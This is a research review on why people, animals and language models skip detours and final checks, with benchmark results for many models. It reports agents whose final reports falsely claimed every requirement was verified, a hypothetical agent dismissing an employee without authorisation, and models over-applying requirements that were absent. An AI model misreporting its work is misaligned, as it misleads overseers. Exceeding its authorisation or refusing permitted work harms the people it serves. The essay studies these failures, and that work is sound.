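When the researchers asked how long each option would take, participants knew that 30 words with T would be quicker than 30 more with G. But those who would have had to double back were more inclined to see their past effort as a waste and the remaining effort as a burden. An animal that bumps into a clear barrier may not know that plastic is solid, and a river-crossing solver may not have looked far enough ahead, but neither kind of ignorance can explain this result.

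Doubling-back aversion resembles the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. But someone who refuses to double back should keep the goal and change the route, whereas someone who falls for the sunk-cost fallacy should give up the goal. Critcher thinks this should make doubling-back aversion easier to avoid, because the person still gets what they wanted.

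All four studies found the effect, in tasks as different as walking and thinking of words, and with both students and online workers. But they are recent and come from a single research team, so independent replications matter more here than for the older puzzles. The large difference in the word study may also depend on how bluntly the researchers described the loss. Offering to throw out people's work might discourage them for reasons other than the lost progress, for example by making the new task seem like a fresh demand from the experimenter. The virtual-reality study is less open to this objection because the layout of the paths, not the wording of an offer, made participants double back.

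In these studies the experimenters put participants on the worse route. Critcher expects the aversion to turning back to be stronger in ordinary life, where it often means admitting one's own mistake. Cho suggests that thinking about the effort one will waste by carrying on may help. The researchers tested neither idea.

### Abandoning a line of thought at a loss

People can also miss a detour because they stop thinking about it too early. An eight-move plan with two options at each move has 2⁸ = 256 possible sequences, too many to consider one by one. People therefore have to leave out whole branches of possibilities, which is called pruning. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) investigated which branches people prune in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*.

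Forty-six volunteers learned to move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost a fixed amount, and the largest gain was 140. On each trial the volunteers had to make a set number of moves, from two to eight, and earn as much as they could. Some moves carried a large loss of 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. When the loss was 140, volunteers could always earn just as much by a sequence that avoided it. When it was smaller, the best sequence sometimes went through the loss to reach the large gain behind it.

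The researchers then compared several models of how people added up the outcomes of a sequence. If a person stops looking ahead with probability γ after each move, a sequence with outcomes r₁, r₂ and r₃ has the value

r₁ + (1 − γ)r₂ + (1 − γ)²r₃

In the pruning model, people stop looking ahead with one probability after a large loss and another after any other outcome. For example, a sequence that loses 70 and then gains 140 is worth 70 in total. A person who stops looking ahead half the time after a large loss would value it at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0, so an alternative worth only 20 would seem better.

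In 40 of the 46 volunteers, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other outcomes. Loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, does not seem to explain this fully. The volunteers weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but including pruning still improved the models after the researchers allowed for this. Volunteers also pruned about as much when it cost them money as when it cost them nothing. Huys and colleagues therefore regard pruning as a reflex rather than a sensible way to save effort.

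Even so, people sometimes choose a path that begins with a large loss. When only three moves remained and the loss was 70, the volunteers often took the loss at once to reach the gain that followed. They tended to avoid the same moves when these came at the end of a five-move problem. In sequences of four or five moves, they found the best solution more often if the loss came in the first half. The pruning model can reproduce this pattern with fixed stopping probabilities, because stopping has different effects at different depths. People are therefore most likely to miss a gain that follows a loss when the problem is long and the loss comes some way into it.

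The same experiment produced a clear case of a direct response in adults. One move lost 20 but led to a box from which the large gain was often available. With at least two moves left, this was the right move, and volunteers made it 90% of the time. With only one move left, they could no longer reach the large gain, yet they still made the losing move on about 40% of trials, when the other key would have earned them 20. The box's usual value influenced them even though they could see how many moves remained.

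*A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* (Faulkner, Huys and colleagues, 2022) repeated the task with 30 people who had depression and 31 who did not. Both groups pruned after large losses. In the original study, volunteers with more signs of low mood had pruned more, but the new study found no relation between pruning and depression. Several researchers worked on both studies. The new study used a large loss of 140, the size at which pruning had not worsened the original volunteers' results, so it confirms that people prune but does not test the more surprising claim that they keep pruning when it does worsen their results.

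### Forgetting the last step

No one can finish the river-crossing puzzle without making the sixth crossing, so a solver who avoids it will get stuck. In many everyday tasks, though, people can leave out a necessary step and still get what they wanted. For example, someone may take a photocopy and leave the original in the machine. Psychologists call this a post-completion error, because the omitted step comes after the person has achieved the main goal.

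Michael Byrne and Susan Bovair (1997) explained such errors by the way people hold goals in working memory. While the main goal is active, it helps keep the remaining steps active too. Once the person reaches the goal, the last step loses this support and may fade from memory before they carry it out. This should happen more often when the person has other things to remember. Byrne and Bovair taught people to operate a simulated spaceship weapon, which included switching off the tracking system after hitting the target. People who also had to remember things for a second task were especially likely to omit this step, even though they had learned the procedure and usually followed it.

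Other groups have since produced post-completion errors in different simulated tasks. For example, Simon Li, Ann Blandford and colleagues (2008) found more of these errors when an interruption came just before the last step. These results make the basic effect fairly secure, although there are other explanations for it besides fading goals. Many cash machines guard against this error by returning the card before the money, because customers who already have their money are more likely to leave without the card.

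A post-completion error differs from a failed detour because the omitted last step does not lead away from the goal, and the only tempting alternative to it is stopping. The same is true of final checks, since the solver already has an answer.

### Making errors or moves more expensive

Knowles and Delaney tried to make people more careful by penalising illegal moves. Whenever a student in the penalty group let the orcs outnumber the hobbits, the screen turned black, and the student had to rate ten words for pleasantness before going on. This took at least half a minute. Students in the control group saw only a message that the move was illegal.

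In one experiment, 81 students solved the puzzle twice, and the penalty applied only the first time. Over the two attempts, the penalty group averaged 2.35 illegal moves per puzzle, compared with 6.48 in the control group. The penalty did not reduce the number of legal moves students made to reach the other bank.

They might have done this by getting better at applying one particular rule or by remembering to check more often. To find out, the researchers gave another 77 students a second puzzle with the same structure as the river puzzle but a very different story and rules, about removing unstable isotopes from a beaker. Nobody faced a penalty on the second puzzle, but students who had faced one on the first averaged 3.38 illegal moves, compared with 7.02 for the others. Skill at counting hobbits and orcs would not have helped them much with the isotopes, so a general habit of checking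 is the more likely explanation.

Control students who solved the same puzzle twice made fewer illegal moves the second time, but practice on one puzzle did not help with the disguised version. Both results agree with experiments that Stephen Reed, George Ernst and Ranan Banerji published in 1974. Practice seems mainly to teach people how to check particular rules, while a penalty seems to make them check more.

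Some students thought aloud while solving the puzzle, so the researchers could observe checking more directly. Among the 16 who did so without a penalty, those who considered and rejected more illegal moves also made fewer of them, after the researchers adjusted for the number of legal moves. This is a correlation in a small group, but it fits the idea that some people check more than others. The penalty had an effect in all three of Knowles and Delaney's experiments. However, they followed students no further than a test immediately after the first puzzle, so they did not establish whether students stayed careful for a day or a week.

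Making every move more laborious has a different effect from increasing the penalty for errors. Kenton O'Hara and Stephen Payne (1998) had people solve a sliding-tile puzzle in which moves were either quick or laborious to enter. People in the laborious condition thought for longer between moves and needed fewer of them. Gunnvald Svendsen (1991) found something similar with the Tower of Hanoi, where people who typed commands made fewer errors than people who moved the discs directly on the screen. When moves are easy to make, people can find out what a move does by trying it, so planning saves them little effort.

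These experiments penalized people for each move, not for thinking time. A solver could avoid penalties by planning more, but not by skipping a necessary move, because that would leave the puzzle unsolved. In a task that accepted an incomplete solution, a penalty per step could just as easily lead people to skip steps as to plan more.

Researchers have also tried to reduce the need for checking. Kenneth Kotovsky and Herbert Simon (1990) displayed all the legal moves at every stage of a difficult puzzle based on Chinese rings. People made fewer illegal moves, backtracked less, and finished sooner and in fewer moves. Jiajie Zhang and Donald Norman (1994) built some of the rules into the objects in versions of the Tower of Hanoi, so people no longer had to remember those rules and made fewer illegal moves. Knowles and Delaney argue that such changes remove the need for care rather than making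 people more careful. On that view, there is no reason to expect the benefit to last once the display is gone.

Displaying possible moves has not had a consistent effect. Schmalhofer and Polson gave 120 students the larger river puzzle, with five missionaries and five cannibals. Two groups of 40 saw a list of possible moves and the position each would lead to, in one of two orders, while the remaining 40 saw only the current position. All three groups needed about 27 or 28 legal moves on average, and they did not differ reliably in illegal moves or speed. The students had apparently ignored the list. An earlier experiment with the same procedure had found that a list did help with puzzles about pouring water between jugs, so the procedure was probably not the reason the list made no difference here. Schmalhofer and Polson concluded that river-crossing solvers do not normally work out where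 a move will lead before they make it, and so had little use for a display of the resulting positions.

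## A model of skipped steps and the predictions it yields

A solver may skip a necessary step because the step seems to lead away from the goal, or because it has learned that the step's benefit doesn't justify the effort. The findings on detours mostly suggest the first explanation, but only the second explains skipped checks, since a check moves the solver neither toward the goal nor away from it.

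### Distance and lookahead

Suppose a solver uses only means-ends analysis and always picks the move that most reduces its estimated distance to the goal. This works until it reaches a local minimum, a position where every available move increases the estimate. Let k be the number of moves the solver must make before the next one can bring the estimate below its value at the local minimum. The solver must look more than k moves ahead to find the detour, because no position within k moves has a lower estimate.

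The count k includes moves that only recover earlier progress. In the river-crossing puzzle, suppose the estimate is the number of people still to cross. After an ordinary return trip, the next full boat more than makes up the loss, so looking two moves ahead is enough. From the sixth crossing onwards, however, the number of people across goes from four to two, four, three and then five, so k is 3 and the solver must look four moves ahead. This fits the stall before the sixth crossing but not the one before the third, where the same estimate favours the correct move.

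The computation needed to look further ahead grows quickly. *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works* (Hoffmann, 2011) studies a planning program that searches widely only when it gets stuck. It proves that in 17 of 30 standard planning domains, the distance out of a local minimum stays below a fixed limit however large the problem, at least with an idealised estimate. Thirteen of those domains have no local minima. A solver that looks only a few steps ahead can therefore look competent on many tasks and still fail when one requires a real detour.

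The estimate can itself leave out a step. Hoffmann's is calculated as if actions never undo anything. In one of his examples, a vehicle has to swap two objects between two places. This takes six actions: two loadings, two unloadings, a drive there and a drive back. The estimate is five because it treats the vehicle as still at its starting place after it has driven away, and so omits the drive back.

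A solver with little lookahead can still succeed if it has learned the value of intermediate states. For example, someone who has learned that holding the key is progress does not need to think ahead to opening the door. Subgoals, such as the intermediate stop in the grid search by Correa and colleagues, help in a similar way.

People are sometimes less short-sighted than this model. *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (Fakhari, 2017) blocked the best path through a grid that participants had learned by experience. Most participants planned optimally before the change, and they could revise their plans after it. Of the 12 models compared, those that learned how the environment worked and used that knowledge to plan explained the new routes better than simple heuristics did.

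### When a check costs more than it earns

Research on how people ration their thinking offers a rule for the second case. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, apply it to chains of thought. A computation is worth doing if the expected improvement in the result exceeds its cost, which they take to be proportional to the number of tokens. For a check, this becomes

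p × r × R > c × n

where p is the probability that the answer is wrong, r the share of errors that the check repairs, R the reward for a correct answer, c the penalty per token and n the number of tokens the check takes.

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, 5% of answers are wrong, and a check corrects 80% of the errors. The check raises the average reward by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, from 0.95 to 0.99. But if it takes 500 tokens, each penalised at 0.0001, the total penalty of 0.05 lowers the average to 0.94. Training therefore discourages the check, although it would prevent four errors in every 100 answers. Training would favour the check if it took fewer than 400 tokens, or if more than 6.25% of answers were wrong without it.

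These numbers are invented, but measured gains are similar in size. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined what eight reasoning models wrote after reaching a first answer to a mathematics problem. This further reasoning took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. At the example's penalty per token, such a gain would offset 140 to 350 tokens. The assumed repair rate of 80% may also be too high. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) reports that command-line agents repaired only about 49% of the errors that their checks had correctly identified, and that the checks missed some errors.

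An average error rate can hide large differences between problems. If nine problems in ten have an error rate of 1% and the tenth has one of 41%, the average is 5%, but the gain from checking is 0.008 on the easy problems and 0.328 on the hard one. A model that can distinguish them should keep the check for the hard one. De Sabbata and colleagues found that models trained with their reward wrote less on easy questions than on hard ones, so a penalty on tokens need not remove reasoning indiscriminately.

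Training can act on this sum without any model working it out. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation from biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its association with reproductive success. In a small simulation of reinforcement learning, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, much as the equation predicted. Even a useful check could disappear if models wrote it mainly in attempts that had already gone wrong, because it would then correlate negatively with reward.

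If nobody grades the harm that a check prevents, R is zero and so is the gain. For example, an agent that dismisses an employee without authorisation loses nothing in training if the score depends only on whether the dismissal went through. Any length penalty then favours skipping the check, however serious the harm. Without a length penalty, the reward favours neither keeping the check nor skipping it.

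### Six predictions

The two mechanisms and the findings on animals and people suggest six predictions about language models. These predictions are inferences, since the animal and human studies made no claims about language models. Only the prediction about naming omitted steps has a close precedent in the language-model research discussed here.

| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
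|---|---|
| A nearer or more salient answer causes more omissions. | Omissions stay level or fall when only the cue to the direct response grows stronger. |
| Models can name the step they omitted. | Asked in a fresh session what the task requires, models usually fail to name the steps they omit. |
| Models omit steps that undo progress more often than equally long forward steps. | The two kinds of step have equal omission rates once researchers match them for length and difficulty. |
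| Under pressure to be brief, models first drop the checks that come after they reach the goal. | Earlier steps disappear first, or the position of a check makes no difference. |
| Costlier errors bring more planning. | Copies of a model trained with a larger penalty for errors plan and check no more than other copies. |
| Practice on one detour transfers narrowly. | Training on one kind of detour reduces omissions about as much on unrelated kinds. |

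Many animals find a detour harder when they can see the food. The lookahead model alone doesn't explain this, because the way round a clear wall is as long as the way round an opaque one. It also has to assume that a salient goal seems closer than it is. For a language model, a salient answer might be one that the prompt mentions or that usually follows similar wording, and the lookahead model would then predict more skipped steps when there is such an answer. Results from the graded versions of everyday questions like the car-wash one already fit this prediction, although they measure wrong answers rather than skipped steps directly.

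An animal that has learned the way round an opaque cylinder but then bumps into a clear one seems not to use what it knows. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model that had to fetch a key on a text map before it could pass a locked door. In three selected examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. These examples show that the problem occurs but don't establish how often. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a model chose repeatedly among options with uncertain payoffs. Its written calculations identified the best option 89% of the time, but it did not reliably act on them. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that large models were better at recognising unhelpful thoughts than at recovering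 from them. They identified such thoughts almost perfectly, yet did worse when researchers inserted them into their reasoning.

Asking a model whether it carried out a step would be a poor test. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed agent runs, 35 of which ended with a final report. In every report, the agent wrote that it had verified every requirement. A better test would be to ask the model what the task requires, without hinting that anything is missing, and compare its answer with a record of its actions.

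The prediction about undoing progress helps to separate the two mechanisms. Suppose one task requires an agent to remove a working but outdated program before installing a new one, and another requires it to add a component, with both steps taking the same number of tokens. If the steps matter equally to the reward, the effort of checking gives the agent no reason to skip one more often than the other. Under the lookahead model, the agent should skip the removal more often, because removing the program seems to take it further from a working system. People's refusal to double back suggests that this difference could persist even when the agent knows the backward route is quicker.

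Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, attributed people's forgetting a final step to a heavy load on working memory. That is a poor explanation for a language model whose instructions are still in its input. The extra work of checking is a better explanation, because omitting the final check in the example loses only 0.04 of reward, whereas omitting a step that the answer depends on can lose the whole reward of 1.

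A fair test would put the same check before the answer in one version of a task and after it in another. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) recounts a similar experiment on people. Moving the last step to before the end of the main task eliminated the error of skipping it, while praise, retraining and reports of poor performance helped no more than practice. There is already some evidence against the prediction for models. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, ten agents started some kind of check after 99.5% of their complete solutions. They may not have carried out the required check, but they evidently don't just stop when they have an answer.

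O'Hara and Payne (1999), in *Planning and the user interface*, found that people planned more even when only the undo command took more time or effort to use. In the worked example, doubling the reward at stake raises the gain from the check to 0.08, which exceeds the 0.05 deducted for making it. This applies to consequences of errors that a model meets in training. A warning in the prompt that errors have serious consequences may have no effect unless training has taught the model to respond to such warnings.

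Narrow transfer is probably the least certain of the six predictions. Learned values belong to particular states, so learning to fetch a key should not help a model notice a missing approval. But a general habit of checking might carry over to other tasks. Practice on the river-crossing puzzle did not help students with a disguised version, but a penalty for illegal moves did. Tests on models should therefore measure separately whether training teaches a particular route and whether it teaches checking.

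### Where the analogy may fail

Köhler assumed that sighted animals head straight for food without having to learn to. A language model's direct response, by contrast, comes from training, so different training could weaken it or replace it with another. A model trained on many trick questions might even treat a straightforward question as one that needs a detour.

Thinking also takes tokens for models, while it takes time and effort for people, and the two often rise together. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, found that two models wrote more on problems that took people longer, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91 within six kinds of task. Changing the models' effort setting had little effect on how many tokens they wrote, which suggests that training had largely fixed how they divided their reasoning among problems. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning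 models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a similar correlation when the task was to infer a likely explanation, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match on tasks with invented words. Even where the match is close, training doesn't penalise a model for using more tokens unless the developers add such a penalty. Without one, the second mechanism would not lead a model to drop a check that improves the graded result.

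Learning from human text could make models resemble people for other reasons. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested models on six kinds of task on which people do worse when they think in words. Writing out reasoning consistently hurt the models on three of them. On one of these, recognising strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%. The effects on the other three were mixed, which the researchers attribute to differences between models and people in memory, ability to imagine movements and familiarity with formal logic. Predictions that depend on human memory or bodies are therefore riskier than those that depend on language.

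Human text also contains solutions to famous puzzles, so a model may solve the standard river-crossing problem from memory without any lookahead, and tests therefore need unfamiliar problems. Imitation of how people write is harder to rule out. People leave steps out of what they write, and a model that imitated them could fulfil several of the predictions even if neither mechanism was at work. Comparing copies of one model trained with different rewards also helps here, because all the copies have learned from the same human text.

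## Language models on problems where the direct answer is wrong

The car-wash question of February 2026 asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash a given distance away. Walking is much more tempting at 10 metres than at 10 kilometres, but the car has to be at the car wash in both cases. Li and colleagues used this to measure how much the distance and the unstated need for the car each contribute to a model's answer.

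They studied seven models that anyone can download, five from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. The models did not write answers. Instead, the researchers ended each prompt with the word "Final:" and read off the probabilities that the model gave to "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Their score is the log-odds of walking against driving:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

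At a score of 0 the two answers are equally likely, and each extra point multiplies the odds of walking by about 2.7. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave walking the higher probability in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2 (odds of nine to one) to 13.8 (about a million to one). Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen3-4B, with four billion parameters, scored 13.8, the 8B version 4.7 and the 14B version 12.0.

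The same six models did little better when the errand was to fill the tank at a petrol station 50 metres away or to replace a flat tyre at a shop 80 metres away. Across all three errands, they preferred the right answer on 9 of 108 prompts.

### How far the requirement shifts the answer

The researchers then asked the same question with the car wash at 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. As a control, they asked the models whether to walk or drive to a coffee shop at the same distances, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. A model that treated the need to have the car at the car wash as decisive would favour driving there about as strongly at 10 metres as at 10 kilometres, however much it favoured walking to a nearby coffee shop.

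None of the models showed such a constant preference. In all seven, the preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance in much the same way as the preference for walking to the coffee shop (correlation of at least 0.80), but it was lower by a roughly constant amount. The six failing models began to favour driving at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, so their correct answers at those distances depended a good deal on the length of the walk.

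The exception was GPT-OSS-120B, which favoured driving in all six phrasings, with an average score of −2.4. A comparison with Qwen3-32B at 10 metres suggests why.

| Model | Score for coffee shop | Score for car wash | Difference | Preferred answer for car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −3.5 | walk |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.0 | drive |

The requirement affected Qwen3-32B slightly more than GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B reached the right answer because it hardly favoured walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

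These scores measure which answer a model favours before it writes any reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B lost its advantage when it wrote its answers out. In a wider test by Li and colleagues, with 500 everyday questions and 14 models, it was right only 31.7% of the time when the hidden requirement was that an object had to be at the destination. The questions differed from those in the distance experiment, so the results are not strictly comparable, but they give little reason to think that its earlier advantage came from better understanding.

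In the wider test, the 14 models also did worst on the kind of hidden requirement in the car-wash question, where an object has to be at the destination. They averaged 61.5% on these questions, compared with 82% to 93% on the four other kinds, such as a shop that is closed or does not offer the service. Another experiment, with six of the downloadable models, varied the price of a cheaper shop that could not do the job. The models' preferences still moved with the price, but five of the six chose the suitable shop at every price. A hidden requirement can therefore outweigh a tempting cue even when the cue still influences the model, but the need to bring an object along often failed to outweigh it.

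### People and later models

Many people objected that humans would fail the question too. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports a survey in which 71.5% of 10,000 people chose "drive" over "walk" when given no further context. Wunderlich's company, Opper, which sells access to language models, also asked 53 models the question ten times each in February 2026. Seven models chose "drive" more often than the people did. Five of these were right every time, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and 33 models were never right.

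The human figure probably understates what people can do, since someone clicking through an online survey may not read carefully. Li and colleagues' raters chose the right action about 96% of the time when a hidden requirement applied, but that figure overstates human accuracy because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters had largely agreed. Neither percentage measures how consistently an individual answers. Even if three in ten people get a survey question wrong, many people could still be right nearly every time, whereas a model that says "walk" ten times in ten has a stable preference for the wrong answer.

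Some correct answers gave reasons unrelated to the need to have the car at the wash. Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended driving in four of its ten runs, on the grounds that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closer to the relevant reason in a wrong answer. It wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but still chose walking.

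Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, attributed most failures to small models and to models with their "thinking" switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support him. Grok-4.1 was right eight times in ten with reasoning and never without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right only two times in ten. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, said the question no longer works as a test because models have learned it from the internet. That may be true of later models, but it is unlikely to explain the correct answers in February, since Wunderlich published the test four days after the original post.

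Tests of later models therefore need new questions. Li and colleagues ran their 100 paired questions on ten models in July 2026. In 16 of the pairs, the requirement was that an object be present, and the middle column below shows the share of answers that respected this requirement when it applied. The last column covers all 100 pairs and shows the share of answers that still respected a requirement after the researchers had removed it, so lower is better.

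| Model | Right when an object had to be present | Applied a requirement that was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 12% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96% | 19% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 85% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 60% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 28% | 39% |

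The best models had largely stopped missing the requirement, and most of their remaining errors came from being too cautious. GPT-5.4, though recent, still missed it more than half the time. One question asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to one's car, and the ten models together chose driving only 46% of the time. Sixteen scenarios are too few to rank models with similar scores, but enough to distinguish a score of 100% from one of 47%.

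### Noticing the problem and going ahead anyway

A model that gives the direct response may have failed to notice the obstacle, or may have noticed it and carried on. In July 2026, Wu and colleagues tried to separate these cases with 1,145 requests that nobody could fulfil as stated, such as one for a plan to carry water in a slotted spoon. Each request included numbers that invited a calculation. To succeed, a model had to point out the problem and not produce the plan.

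Claude Opus 4.7 did best, succeeding on 54.8% of the requests, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. On the requests most like the car-wash question, where a tool lacked a property that the task needed, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 52.8% and Claude Opus 4.7 on only 30.3%. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote requests until a strong model failed them and then selected from those. The task also differs from a detour problem because the right response is often to stop.

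GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but complied anyway on 44.0% of all requests, and noticed it and declined on 27.1%. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 13.5% and 54.8%. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 complied 86.2% of the time after noticing the problem, but this overstates the rate because their calculation leaves out the requests that the model correctly declined.

When the researchers removed the surrounding story from such cases, the four models they tested supplied the underlying fact more than 90% of the time. This is limited support for the prediction that models can name the steps they omit, because the researchers chose cases in which the model had already mentioned the problem. A harder and more informative test would use answers that showed no awareness of the problem.

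Models also failed more often on requests with more numbers, within every type of impossibility. That fits the prediction that a more salient answer causes more omissions, though requests with many numbers may also be harder in other ways. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026, and none of the car-wash studies covers the stronger models released since.

### What a prompt can change

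If a model knows that a car wash needs a car, an instruction might be enough to make it use that knowledge. In Jo's experiment, requiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write under four headings (situation, task, action and result) raised its success rate to 85%, although the instruction added no facts. Telling the model about the user instead, including that the car was parked in the driveway, raised the rate only to 30%. In all 17 successful replies under the four headings, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the three failures it described the task as getting the person there. The task heading seems to have helped by making the model state the goal before it considered the distance.

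The benefit did not reliably carry over to a longer prompt. In a March 2026 follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 using a real job-interview coaching application. With the short structured prompt alone, the model answered correctly in all 20 initial trials and all 100 further trials. The application's own prompt contained the same four headings among more than 60 lines of other instructions. With that prompt, the model answered correctly in none of 20 trials with one user profile and six of 20 with another.

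Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to give its conclusion first. One reply began by recommending a walk, then worked through the four headings and correctly noted that the car had to be there. This explanation is plausible because a model writes from left to right and cannot delete its opening line. But the long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate and set rules about style and length, and none of the three conditions changed only the order of reasoning. It also wasn't typical for a reply to notice the requirement late. In the condition with no correct answers, Jo's scoring found no reply that mentioned it at all.

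A prompt can also raise the number of correct answers by making a model more cautious in general. Jo could not test for this directly, having included no question on which walking was right, but the structured replies all named the requirement, so caution alone is an unlikely explanation for them. Li and colleagues did find this kind of caution in other tests. They tried three general instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions for success, and to break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction reliably improved a model's ability to tell when a requirement applied, and the gain was 0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When another instruction asked DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most prominent resource in the question was missing, the model applied requirements that were absent far more often, and its score fell from 0.84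 to about 0.53.

Wu and colleagues had better results with the two models they tested. An open-ended instruction to first consider whether the task was feasible helped more than requiring an explicit verdict. They suspect that models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then ignored it.

### Detours on a map and in a sliding puzzle

A model can answer the car-wash question by supplying one missing fact, but a planning problem requires a whole sequence of moves. A model can fail at such a problem either because it doesn't see that it has to move away from the goal or because it loses track of where its earlier moves have left it.

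Early tests could not easily distinguish a model's failure to accept a detour from its failure to keep track of the layout. In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) borrowed tasks from research on how people and rodents learn routes. They described a set of connected rooms in words. In the detour condition, they then closed part of a known route, so the model had to find another way. The eight models, of which GPT-4 was the most capable, had some success on simple layouts. On others they invented connections between rooms, went round in loops or took needlessly long routes. When a model invents a connection, it has failed to keep track of the layout, so its answer is little evidence of whether it would accept a detour. The models are also long obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

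The 8-puzzle allows a more exact analysis. Eight numbered tiles and one empty space fill a three-by-three grid, and each move slides a neighbouring tile into the space. The starting board on the left below comes from *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025). The middle board is a local minimum, where a solver that uses only means-ends analysis gets stuck.

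| Start | After five moves | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 3 1 | · 3 1 | 1 2 3 |
| 7 5 · | 4 5 2 | 4 5 6 |
| 8 6 2 | 7 8 6 | 7 8 · |

A common measure of distance adds up how many squares each tile is from its proper place, counting along rows and columns. The starting board is at distance 11. Sliding tiles 2, 6, 8, 7 and 4 in that order reduces the distance by one each time, to 6, and at each step no other move would reduce it. From there the solver can only slide the 4 back or slide the 3 to the left, and either move increases the distance.

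Every move in this puzzle changes the distance by exactly one, up or down. If a solution takes L moves and the starting distance is D, the number of moves that lead away from the goal is therefore

(L − D) / 2

One of the models solved this board in 15 moves, so (15 − 11) / 2 = 2 of its moves increased the distance. These were the third and fourth moves, which took one tile out of its correct place and pushed another further away.

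Schepanowski and Ling gave four models 50 random boards to solve without programs or other tools. GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% of the boards with only the rules, and 30% when the prompt included worked examples of a search guided by this kind of distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one board with the rules-only prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B solved none under any prompt. Both failed mainly through tracking errors much like the invented doors, making illegal moves such as sliding a tile that was not next to the space.

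The researchers then kept track of the board for the model. After each move, they showed it the current board, a list of the legal moves and the move it had just made, and asked for one more. The model had up to 50 moves, and the hardest board needs 31. No model solved any of the puzzles. Schepanowski and Ling describe models that went in loops or chose moves that brought the board no closer to the goal.

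GPT-5-Thinking had solved some boards when it had to do its own tracking, so an inability to accept detours probably doesn't fully explain the models' failures when they were given an accurate board. In the one-move format, each prompt included the model's previous move but none of its earlier positions, so it could detect an immediate reversal but not a longer loop. The model also had to plan afresh for each move, with no record of where any detour it had begun was supposed to lead. A fairer test would keep the model's plan and list the boards it had already visited.

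### Lookahead that the model does not use

Researchers can examine a model's plans directly by reading its written reasoning. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play one another at four-in-a-row on a board of four rows and nine columns, where players may place a piece on any empty square. The analysis covers the 14 models with complete reasoning traces, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release only summaries of their models' reasoning. They used GPT-5 to extract a search tree from each trace, which records the moves the model considered, the replies it expected and its answers to those replies.

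In their deepest lines, the models looked ahead an average of only 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Earlier research on the same game estimated that people look four to six moves ahead, and experts further. However, that research inferred human depth from the moves people chose, while the models' depth counts only what they wrote down.

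Models that searched more won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, built larger search trees and won more games on its high reasoning setting than on its medium one. The benefit came from considering more first moves. Once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves, search depth made no detectable difference to the win rate, though a comparison of 14 models could easily miss a modest effect.

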